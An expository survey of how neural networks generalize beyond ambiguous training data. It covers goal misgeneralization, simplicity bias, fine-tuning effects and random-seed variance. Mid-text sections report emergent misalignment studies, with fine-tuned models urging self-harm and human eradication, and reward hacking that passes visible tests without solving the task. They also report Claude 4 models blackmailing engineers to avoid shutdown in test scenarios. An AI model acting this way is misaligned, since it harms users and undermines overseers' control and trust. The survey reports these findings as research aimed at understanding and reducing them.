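In reinforcement learning, an agent acts by trial and error, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the coin experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at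 the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually went past it and continued skillfully to the end.

They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but appears to pursue a different goal. The reward was for the coin and nothing else, so a badly written reward was not the cause. But in training, the agent got the coin if and only if it reached the end of the level. Training changes the network only through its observations, actions and rewards, and these would have been the same if the developer had wanted the agent to run to the right and rewarded exactly that. No learning method could tell from those records alone which goal the developer had in mind.

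"Go to the end" could mean heading for the end wall or simply moving right. To see which the agent was doing, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions. It gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

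The agent may not have ignored the coin completely, since Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with one that picks at random among three rightward moves. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference.

Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Those training levels had no coins on the left, so the agents' bias must have favored a rule that also worked there. Once "go to the far end" no longer worked, "go to the coin" was probably the simplest rule that did.

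Such a small share of informative levels isn't always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in one corner. Standard training kept producing mice that went to the corner until the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere reached about 10%. The reason is the same as for rare examples in a dataset. If each level is worth at most one point and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average.

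Their remedy is to train mostly on levels where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese isn't in the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. They prove that an ideal version of the method prevents goal misgeneralization, and in the corner maze, the practical versions succeeded when 1% of levels were separating levels. But the method can't train on levels that never occur unless it can create them.

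It is less clear that simplicity explains which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues infer that going right is easier to learn, but they did not measure its complexity. In another of their mazes, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, going by color rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects such as red crosses and found that shape usually mattered more than color. A single score per object predicted the agents' more frequent choice in about 90% of new pairs, so their preferences were fairly consistent. But if color were always simpler than shape, or always more complex, a preference for simplicity would not predict both results.

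The ambiguity also arises for systems that answer questions. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI that reports on the weather and earns reward when its developers judge an answer correct. It could learn to say what it believes or to say what the developers would judge correct. The two policies agree where the developers can check the answer, but they can differ on whether the sun was shining if the developers have no measurement of sunshine. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback based only on behavior cannot guarantee that the system learns the honest policy, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't give the probability of learning either policy, which depends on the system's inductive bias.

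### How much to blame the data

A preference for simple functions can be defended on the grounds that it works well on average, but an average over many tasks gives little assurance about a particular one. Even *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* accepts that the preference works well on average. Its evidence from image classification supports this, as does the finding that real datasets compress well.

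A second defense is that the data are at fault. The developers of the coin agent put every coin in the same place, and varying the position of a few nearly solved the problem. Changing the data is often the most practical remedy, but the bias is still part of the explanation. In the experiment with the blurred feature, the data contained many perfect clues, yet the networks used the imperfect one. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the preference can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's. Geirhos and colleagues add that shortcuts rarely disappear when developers just collect more data.

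The form of the input can also be responsible, since simplicity always depends on how something is described. A feature whose classes alternate in five bands would be simple if preprocessing folded the bands of each class together, and Hermann and colleagues changed a network's preference just by making one feature stronger. But whoever chooses the representation must already know which features matter, and so supplies a bias by hand.

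Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to work out when simplicity helps. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. For N examples, the cost of a rule is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.3, and the intended rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.05. The shortcut is cheaper up to 3,600 examples, and the intended rule beyond that. Now add a third rule that also uses reliable but local clues, such as the marks of particular hospitals, with L = 10,000 and D = 0. It becomes the cheapest after 180,000 examples, and it may fail at a new hospital. More data first helps and then hurts, and between those two points the preference for simplicity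 protects the intended rule.

Marty and colleagues tested this with colored digits that carried small watermarks. The color was a simple but unreliable clue, and using the watermarks required memorizing many patterns. They report that networks moved from one kind of clue to another in the order the theory predicts. The theory only approximates training by treating it as ideal compression, but it explains how the same preference can favor a shortcut in one dataset and rule one out in another.

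A preference for simple functions helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the data well, but it misleads when a simpler rule fits as well or nearly as well. For the cats and dogs with a red pixel, the intended rule is slightly simpler than the reversing rule, at least in ordinary terms. In CoinRun, going right was apparently simpler than finding the coin. In both cases, the competing rules fit the training data equally well, so D is the same for each, and more data from the same source would not change which one the preference favors.

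## The view that pretraining supplies the bias

Most of the networks discussed so far started from random parameters, but developers usually make a specialized language model by fine-tuning a pretrained one. If the fine-tuning examples fit several rules, pretraining may have made one rule much easier to learn than the others.

### Why fine-tuning reuses existing features

In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the exact solution closest to its starting weights. Large networks aren't linear, but fine-tuning usually changes them only a little too. Many developers limit the change deliberately with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method keeps a pretrained table of weights W₀ fixed, trains two thin tables B and A, and adds their product:

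W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B, and α controls the size of the update. If W₀ is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million entries, while at rank 8 the two thin tables have 64,000 in total. Such an update has little capacity to build new features, so it probably works mostly by changing how the network uses the features it already has.

A small calculation shows how this can settle an ambiguity. Suppose a pretrained network represents a grammatical feature of each sentence with strength a and a surface feature, such as the presence of a certain word, with strength b. In every fine-tuning example, the two features point to the same label. If we train only a last layer, starting from zero, gradient descent gives the features weights proportional to a and b. For a new sentence in which they point to opposite labels, the output is proportional to

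a² − b²

With a = 1 and b = 3, the network follows the surface feature. With the strengths reversed, it follows grammar, even though the fine-tuning examples and labels are the same. Hermann and colleagues found the same effect of availability, but here pretraining sets the strengths.

Pretraining also offers a partial answer to Goodman's puzzle. The sparsity argument by Aaronson and colleagues depends on a starting set of features. A pretrained network has such a set, and it may well include "cat" as a single feature.

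### Predicting which feature a network adopts

The first good evidence for this view, now mostly of historical interest, comes from language models of around 2018 to 2020, which were tiny by current standards. Researchers fine-tuned them to sort sentences into classes. One of them, BERT, learned to judge whether one sentence implies another. It treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the words were the same. In 90% of the fine-tuning pairs with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did imply the second. Yet a simple classifier could identify who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity with more than 90% accuracy, so BERT represented this information, a better clue than word overlap, but didn't use it.

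Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a network's choice depends on how extractable each feature is. To measure this, they trained the network to detect one feature at a time, on successive blocks of labeled examples. Before the network learned from a block, they charged it −log₂ p bits for each label in it, where p is the probability it gave to that label. The total is the feature's description length, or MDL, and a network that catches on quickly has a low total. For an intended feature t and a shortcut s, they calculated

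MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract than the shortcut. They predicted that the higher the ratio, the fewer counterexamples to the shortcut a network would need before it adopted the intended feature.

They first tested this on a small LSTM without pretraining, which classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always "the sequence contains a 2". When the intended feature was "the sequence contains a 1" (a ratio of about 1.26), the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. The network kept failing when the intended feature was "the first number equals the last" (a ratio of about 0.001), even if a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

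For pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of features for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave almost perfect performance. The correlation between this share and the ratio was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract, the models did not rely on the shortcut even if the two always occurred together in training. So a measurement made before the ambiguous training predicted, at least roughly, how a network would resolve the ambiguity. They acknowledge that they did not show that extractability causes the choice, which would require changing extractability and observing the effect.

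### Representing grammar before relying on it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks that paired a grammatical feature with a surface one. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had its main verb in the "-ing" form and also contained the word "the".

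Even models with little pretraining could learn most of the grammatical features when no other clue was available, but they relied on surface features in the ambiguous tasks. The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that supported only the grammatical rule, to find how many were needed for models to switch to it.

| Words of pretraining | Share of separating sentences at which models switched |
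|---|---|
| 1 million | Had not fully switched at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly switched with none |

The published model had also seen news and general web pages, so the last row differs in the kind of text as well as the amount. Warstadt and colleagues kept the mix of text about the same for the other rows, and the trend is clear there too. During pretraining, the models learned the grammatical features first and tended to rely on them only much later. Even the published model often followed the surface rule, especially when the surface clue was capitalization.

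### Insecure code

Developers now fine-tune chatbots on whole answers instead of class labels, and the examples can leave open something much broader than a rule of grammar. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists other answers from this experiment, in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

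The controls are the most informative part of the experiment. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither did insecure code presented as educational. A model in that control still learned to write insecure code, but the request gave the code a legitimate purpose. Betley and colleagues conclude that the dataset has to imply malicious intent for the effect to appear. The original examples fit "put security holes in code" and "harm the user" equally well, and none of them shows how to answer a question unrelated to code, such as one about dinner.

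They later found the effect in base models, which have had pretraining but no training as a chatbot. When the prompt format labeled the model "Assistant", 58.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6% after secure code. With the label "User_2", the figures were 5.6% and 1.6%. The effect of the fine-tuning was therefore closely tied to the role of an assistant.

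The training data doesn't have to be code to produce broad misalignment, and the change to the network can be very small. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment rates of 9.5% after training on bad sports advice, 16% after bad medical advice and 21.5% after bad financial advice. The researchers used a single LoRA update in one of the model's 48 layers, and over 99.5% of the answers remained coherent. Such a small update seems unlikely to have built a broad pattern of harmful behavior from nothing.

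### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could have learned to give bad advice only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* treats this as a question about inductive bias. It reports that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is more efficient, because it reached a lower training loss for an update of the same size, and more stable, because random changes to the update damaged it less. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a forum post on this work, adds that the researchers obtained the narrow rule by penalizing changes to the model's other behavior. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to the general rule.

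This resembles the choice between the two cat and dog rules. "Give harmful advice" needs one feature, and "give harmful advice if the question is about medicine" needs two. Here the simpler rule is the worse one, although it was the better one for the photos. It is simpler only if the network already has a general feature for harmfulness. The forum post does not explain how pretraining creates such a feature or why it becomes so easy to learn. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result.

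Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the course of training could reduce misalignment without weakening the model's fit to the training data. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules, which vary the size of the optimizer's steps during training. Runs that fitted the advice more closely were generally more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between training loss and alignment score. When one run fitted the advice at least as well as another but stayed better aligned elsewhere, its advantage was at most about two points out of 100 on a 320-question harmfulness test.

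They also tried to predict which questions would get harmful answers. The activity that a question produced in the model before fine-tuning explained about 22% to 52% of the variation in how harmless the answers to it were afterwards. This is direct evidence that the starting network matters, although about half or more of the variation remains unexplained.

The null result covers one model, one dataset and one aspect of the optimizer. In a LessWrong post about work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, the researcher Jason reports that the choice of optimizer strongly affects emergent misalignment, while model size and family hardly matter. Optimizers that concentrate the LoRA update in fewer directions caused more misalignment. So the optimizer can affect how far a behavior spreads even when the pretrained network is the same.

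### One line for several models

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether the spread follows a general pattern. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and measured how often the models did so there (p_ID) and on a topic absent from training (p_OOD). The two rates were related by

Φ⁻¹(p_OOD) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_ID)

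Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In an invented example with α = −1 and β = 0.5, in-domain rates of 10%, 50% and 90% correspond to rates of 5%, 16% and 36% on the new topic.

For each pair of topics, a single line fitted all five models well. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line, which would explain why none of the 29 schedules moved a model off it. But training only three late layers changed the slope. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

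The line was less reliable for a model that the researchers had left out when fitting it, explaining a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers on new topics and 94% in flattering ones. The five models came from different developers, and one of them, Falcon Mamba, isn't a transformer, so architecture can't be the main reason they behave alike. The reason may be that they all learned from large collections of human writing. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not vary the pretraining, and a bias common to all gradient-based training could have the same result.

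### Personas

Many researchers explain these findings with personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. Working out what sort of person wrote a text makes its next words easier to predict, so pretraining should teach a network to represent many kinds of speaker. Later training builds the assistant from these representations. On this account, answers with hidden security holes are evidence about the speaker, and a small update that makes a malicious speaker more likely changes answers on every subject. The educational control fits as well, because a helpful teacher would write insecure code if a student needed an example.

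Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the idea in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* to predict how far a behavior will spread. They suggest that a default persona influences a model's answers under every system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), while each prompt also evokes a local persona. Fine-tuning under a prompt close to the default should change the default persona, so the behavior should appear under every prompt.

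To test this, they trained 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models, four behaviors (such as mentioning goblins) and 15 system prompts. They represented each prompt's persona by the average internal activity the prompt produced over 10,000 web texts, and measured its distance from the average under the default prompt. They defined narrowness as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The greater the distance before fine-tuning, the narrower the behavior tended to be afterwards, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

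They then removed most of the distance by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would under the default one, and afterwards taught it new behaviors under the playful prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking (here, passing the visible tests of a programming task without solving it), but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. The theory does not easily explain why preliminary training that left the distance almost unchanged still reduced narrowness for flattery, to 16.9, and raised it for reward hacking, to 26.0. Distance from the default seems to matter, but other effects of earlier training are nearly as large in some cases.

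### How reliable the effect is

Some of the 2026 studies question how general emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across seeds in only two of 12 open models. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. A single "evil" persona doesn't easily explain another of their findings, that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, for example in how often they deceived or produced abusive text.

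Superficial properties of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. The risky advice produced broad misalignment, about 40 examples of sound advice removed it, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Length therefore explains much of the apparent recovery, but not the original misalignment.

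*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that recasting advice as a coding exchange, or a coding exchange as advice, significantly lowered misalignment. It also identifies a direction in one model's internal activity that was associated with misalignment after training on insecure code. Removing that direction from a second model, trained on bad medical advice, made that model worse, which is evidence against a single mechanism shared by all datasets. These results are still consistent with the idea that networks reuse what is easy to extract, because length and format are very easy to extract and a behavior can become tied to them just as it can to a persona.

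### Economics answers and number sequences

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also shift a model's answers on other topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with factually defensible answers that leaned right or left. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste moved in the same political direction, while its accuracy at school mathematics changed by no more than one percentage point. Some answers, including endorsements of political violence, went much further than anything in the training data.

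Graham and colleagues also put the same examples in the prompt of the original model, without any training. This revealed the direction of the shift, but fine-tuning made it stronger. The original model must therefore already have associated these economic views with the others, presumably because they often go together in what people write. (Betley and colleagues could not produce emergent misalignment with examples in a prompt, so this test doesn't work for every such effect.)

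Another kind of transfer doesn't depend on the meaning of the data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "teacher" model with a system prompt telling it to love cats can pass this preference to a "student" model through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. The teacher continues number sequences, the researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers, and the student trains on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favorite animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although later work found transfer between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

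The kernel approximation suggests why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change Δ in its parameters, and let J describe how the outputs on number sequences respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error, a small step of gradient descent moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

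Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Learning the numbers therefore moves the student partly toward the teacher's parameters, which also affect what it says about animals. In an unrelated model, the same parameters do different things, so there is no reason to expect this. The argument doesn't guarantee that any particular preference will transfer, and a teacher that only has a system prompt has not changed its parameters at all.

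In practice the effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on the LoRA rank. A Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After it trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Removing the system prompt that the student was trained with reduced the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the effect may not be a LoRA artifact in those cases.

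### Teaching reasons as well as behavior

If pretraining supplies a bias, it should show where later training has gaps. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think this happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training was in ordinary chats, but the dilemmas required them to act on their own using software tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model in this position treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues as an AI in such a story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

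Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with answers that discuss ethics and values | About 3% |
| A larger set of these (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
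| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The last dataset resembles the tests least, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet it worked as well as a set 28 times larger, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader alignment assessment. Good behavior in a dilemma is consistent with both "don't take the bait in this kind of scenario" and "act on these values", and an answer that gives reasons favors the second reading. The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

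Another experiment tested the pretrained network's role more directly. Before the usual chat training, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

Good behavior doesn't always spread this far. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas much like the tests reduced misbehavior on the tests but not on separate automated audits. Training on a little bad advice, by contrast, can affect a model's behavior widely. The persona accounts allow for both outcomes, since training may change either the default persona or a local one. But nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen before training a model, or at least measuring it.

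### Whether a learned bias is only more data

A defender of the task-and-data view can argue that data explains all these results, because pretraining examples are also training data. If certain views on economics and crime go together in the pretraining text, the old and new data combined may favor the function that spreads the ideology across topics. "Bias" would then just be a name for the effect of earlier data that the developer no longer considers. This argument is partly right, since the versions of RoBERTa differed mainly in how much text they were trained on, and adding stories to Claude's training changed the data.

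But fine-tuning minimizes a loss on the new examples only, so it doesn't search for the function that best fits the pretraining and fine-tuning data together. Nothing in that loss penalizes a network for forgetting what it learned in pretraining, and how much survives depends on how far the optimizer moves the parameters and in which directions. Subliminal learning is even harder to attribute to the combined data, because the pretraining text would have to connect particular numbers with cats, and the shared parameters explain it better.

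The order of the data matters too. Minder and colleagues pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of text and inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the documents. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only near the end. The two models learned to predict the same total set of tokens and had the same chat training afterward. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the early model gave truthfulness and justice the highest priority, while the late one favored learning and creativity. The early model also chose risky options less often, by about 19 percentage points. The late model was better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers. A theory based only on which functions fit a set of examples leaves out the order of those examples, even if order can be considered part of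 the data.

The objection also doesn't explain what shapes pretraining itself, since a network can't learn its first bias from data. A developer who starts from a pretrained model can't change its pretraining, so for them the training data are the fine-tuning examples. Whatever makes the model generalize from those examples in one way rather than another is then an inductive bias in the ordinary sense, even if the model learned most of it from pretraining text.

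## The view that chance settles what remains

A developer can fix the training data, architecture, optimizer and pretrained network and still get a different function with each new random seed. On this view, when the rest of the procedure allows several functions, the seed determines which one the network learns. Developers don't choose a seed for its effect on inputs that the training data leaves open, so for them the result is a matter of luck.

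### Retraining the same pipeline

D'Amour and colleagues tested this in 2020 on systems close to practical use. They trained each pipeline several times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the models had nearly equal in-distribution scores. They then compared the models on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. They looked for differences that were large, hard to predict from the in-distribution score and too systematic to be noise.

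Fifty copies of a standard image classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A bigger network with much more pretraining performed better on damaged pictures, but the standard deviation of its accuracy still rose from 0.09 points on ordinary pictures to 1.9 on pictures with altered contrast.

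The medical examples include a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, which scored within a range of only 34.6 to 36.6 on a 100-point scale. They then stress-tested the networks by shifting the records to a different time of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. After these changes, two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly in different cases.

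They also trained ten classifiers of retinal photographs, whose performance varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The evidence from ten skin-condition classifiers was weaker. Accuracy varied more between classifiers on some skin types than overall, but for one of the two types they examined most closely, the small number of pictures could explain the difference.

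Small test sets generally make seeds hard to compare. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. Real differences between runs therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, and real differences accounted for about 86% of the variance. Choosing the best-scoring seed can therefore be nearly useless. The smaller model's top 15% of runs on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on another.

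### A hundred copies of BERT

An earlier experiment showed that runs with nearly the same score can differ widely. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the new last layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples.

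The researchers then tested for the word-overlap shortcut with pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the same models lay in separate basins depending on whether they used sentence structure or relied on shared words. Basins are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

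McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that a network is equally likely to reach, so the choice among them is essentially arbitrary. But the choice seems far from even in their results. Guessing would give 50%, so an average of 19% shows a strong tendency to judge by shared words. On passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", no run scored above 4%. The seed affected how strongly a run relied on shared words, but almost all the runs had the same tendency.

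D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment by pretraining a larger BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuning each version 20 times. The pretraining seed also affected the results of many stress tests. In one test, they measured how closely a model's associations between gender and occupation followed American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models with similar scores on the main task. Some of the bias that a network gets from pretraining may therefore depend on the random seed.

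The models in these experiments from 2019 and 2020 differed mostly in degree, so it is hard to say exactly which rules they had learned.

### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Each training string satisfied both conditions or neither, so the two rules gave the same answer for every training string.

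| String | Kind found in training? | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | True | True | True |
| `((()` | Yes | False | False | True |
| `)))(` | Yes | False | False | False |
| `())(` | No | True | False | True |
| `))((` | No | True | False | False |

The first-symbol rule, which outputs "true" whenever a string begins with an opening bracket, turned out to matter even though it does not fit the training data.

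Li and colleagues trained 270 models. They combined three depths, two widths and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. For each of these 18 settings, they used five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data. Every model classified at least 99% of ordinary held-out strings correctly. They then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. A model that follows the equal-count rule accepts all of these, and one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

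When the researchers compared the models' answers to individual strings, the models formed clusters corresponding to the rules. Sixty-six models accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Only three of those 28 rejected every string, so most models in the nesting cluster followed the nesting rule imperfectly.

Depth had a large effect. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule. Two-layer models tended toward it, and only 2% of them rejected fewer than 20% of the strings. Three-layer models varied the most, and 20 of the 90 rejected fewer than 10%. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference. All the LSTMs rejected more than 60% of the strings.

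Weight decay made models with the same depth behave more alike, but it favored the equal-count rule in models with one or three layers and the nesting rule in models with two. If weight decay favors simple rules, which of the two is simpler must depend on the network.

Changing only the starting weights affected the results about as much as changing only the order of the data. In the most extreme cases, either change moved the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. In other settings, chance hardly mattered. All 60 one-layer models with weight decay learned the equal-count rule, and every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay leaned toward nesting. The architecture and the optimizer therefore determine how much the seed affects the result.

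### A discarded rule that returns

Of the 30 one-layer models without weight decay, 18 applied the first-symbol rule to the new strings. They could not have been using it on ordinary strings, where they scored at least 99%. The rule's accuracy there would be about 75%, because it gives the right answer for every properly nested string but for only half of the others.

Li and colleagues think the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. Many one-layer models that ended with the equal-count rule had passed through a stage when their accuracy on the new strings matched the first-symbol rule. They suggest that a network first learns this crude rule and later learns to suppress it on the training distribution, but that the suppression fails on unfamiliar strings, so the old rule determines the answer. Weight decay would gradually remove the suppressed rule, which fits the finding that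 no model trained with weight decay behaved this way.

This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the researchers could check individual answers in only a few saved versions of each model. But the result complicates the idea that training selects one of the rules that fit the data. A network can follow one rule on familiar inputs and a different, worse rule elsewhere, and no test on familiar inputs would reveal the second rule.

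### Predicting the rule from attention

The result of a random choice may still be visible inside the network. Li and colleagues measured how much each model attended to earlier brackets at the end of an ordinary string. In some models, an attention head consistently separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions, which is the distinction the nesting rule depends on.

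Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject more than half of the improperly nested strings. Of all the models that rejected that many, 68% had the head. To test the head as a predictor, the researchers measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
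|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The score of 0.95 counts against a strong version of the chance view, because anyone who had seen other models with the same settings could predict most of the outcome without knowing the seed. But for a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless for predicting it, while the attention pattern still helped.

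The researchers also studied 79 transformers that were trained on the question-formation task and differed essentially only in their seeds. A head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary in ordinary sentences predicted use of MOVE-MAIN with a score of 0.76. The seed affected how these networks processed familiar sentences, even though they all answered them correctly.

The attention pattern does not necessarily cause the behavior it predicts. Forcing the bracket models to spread their attention evenly made models with one type of head follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but made models with another type follow it more. In the question-formation models, disabling the heads made almost no difference.

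### Runs that switch between rules

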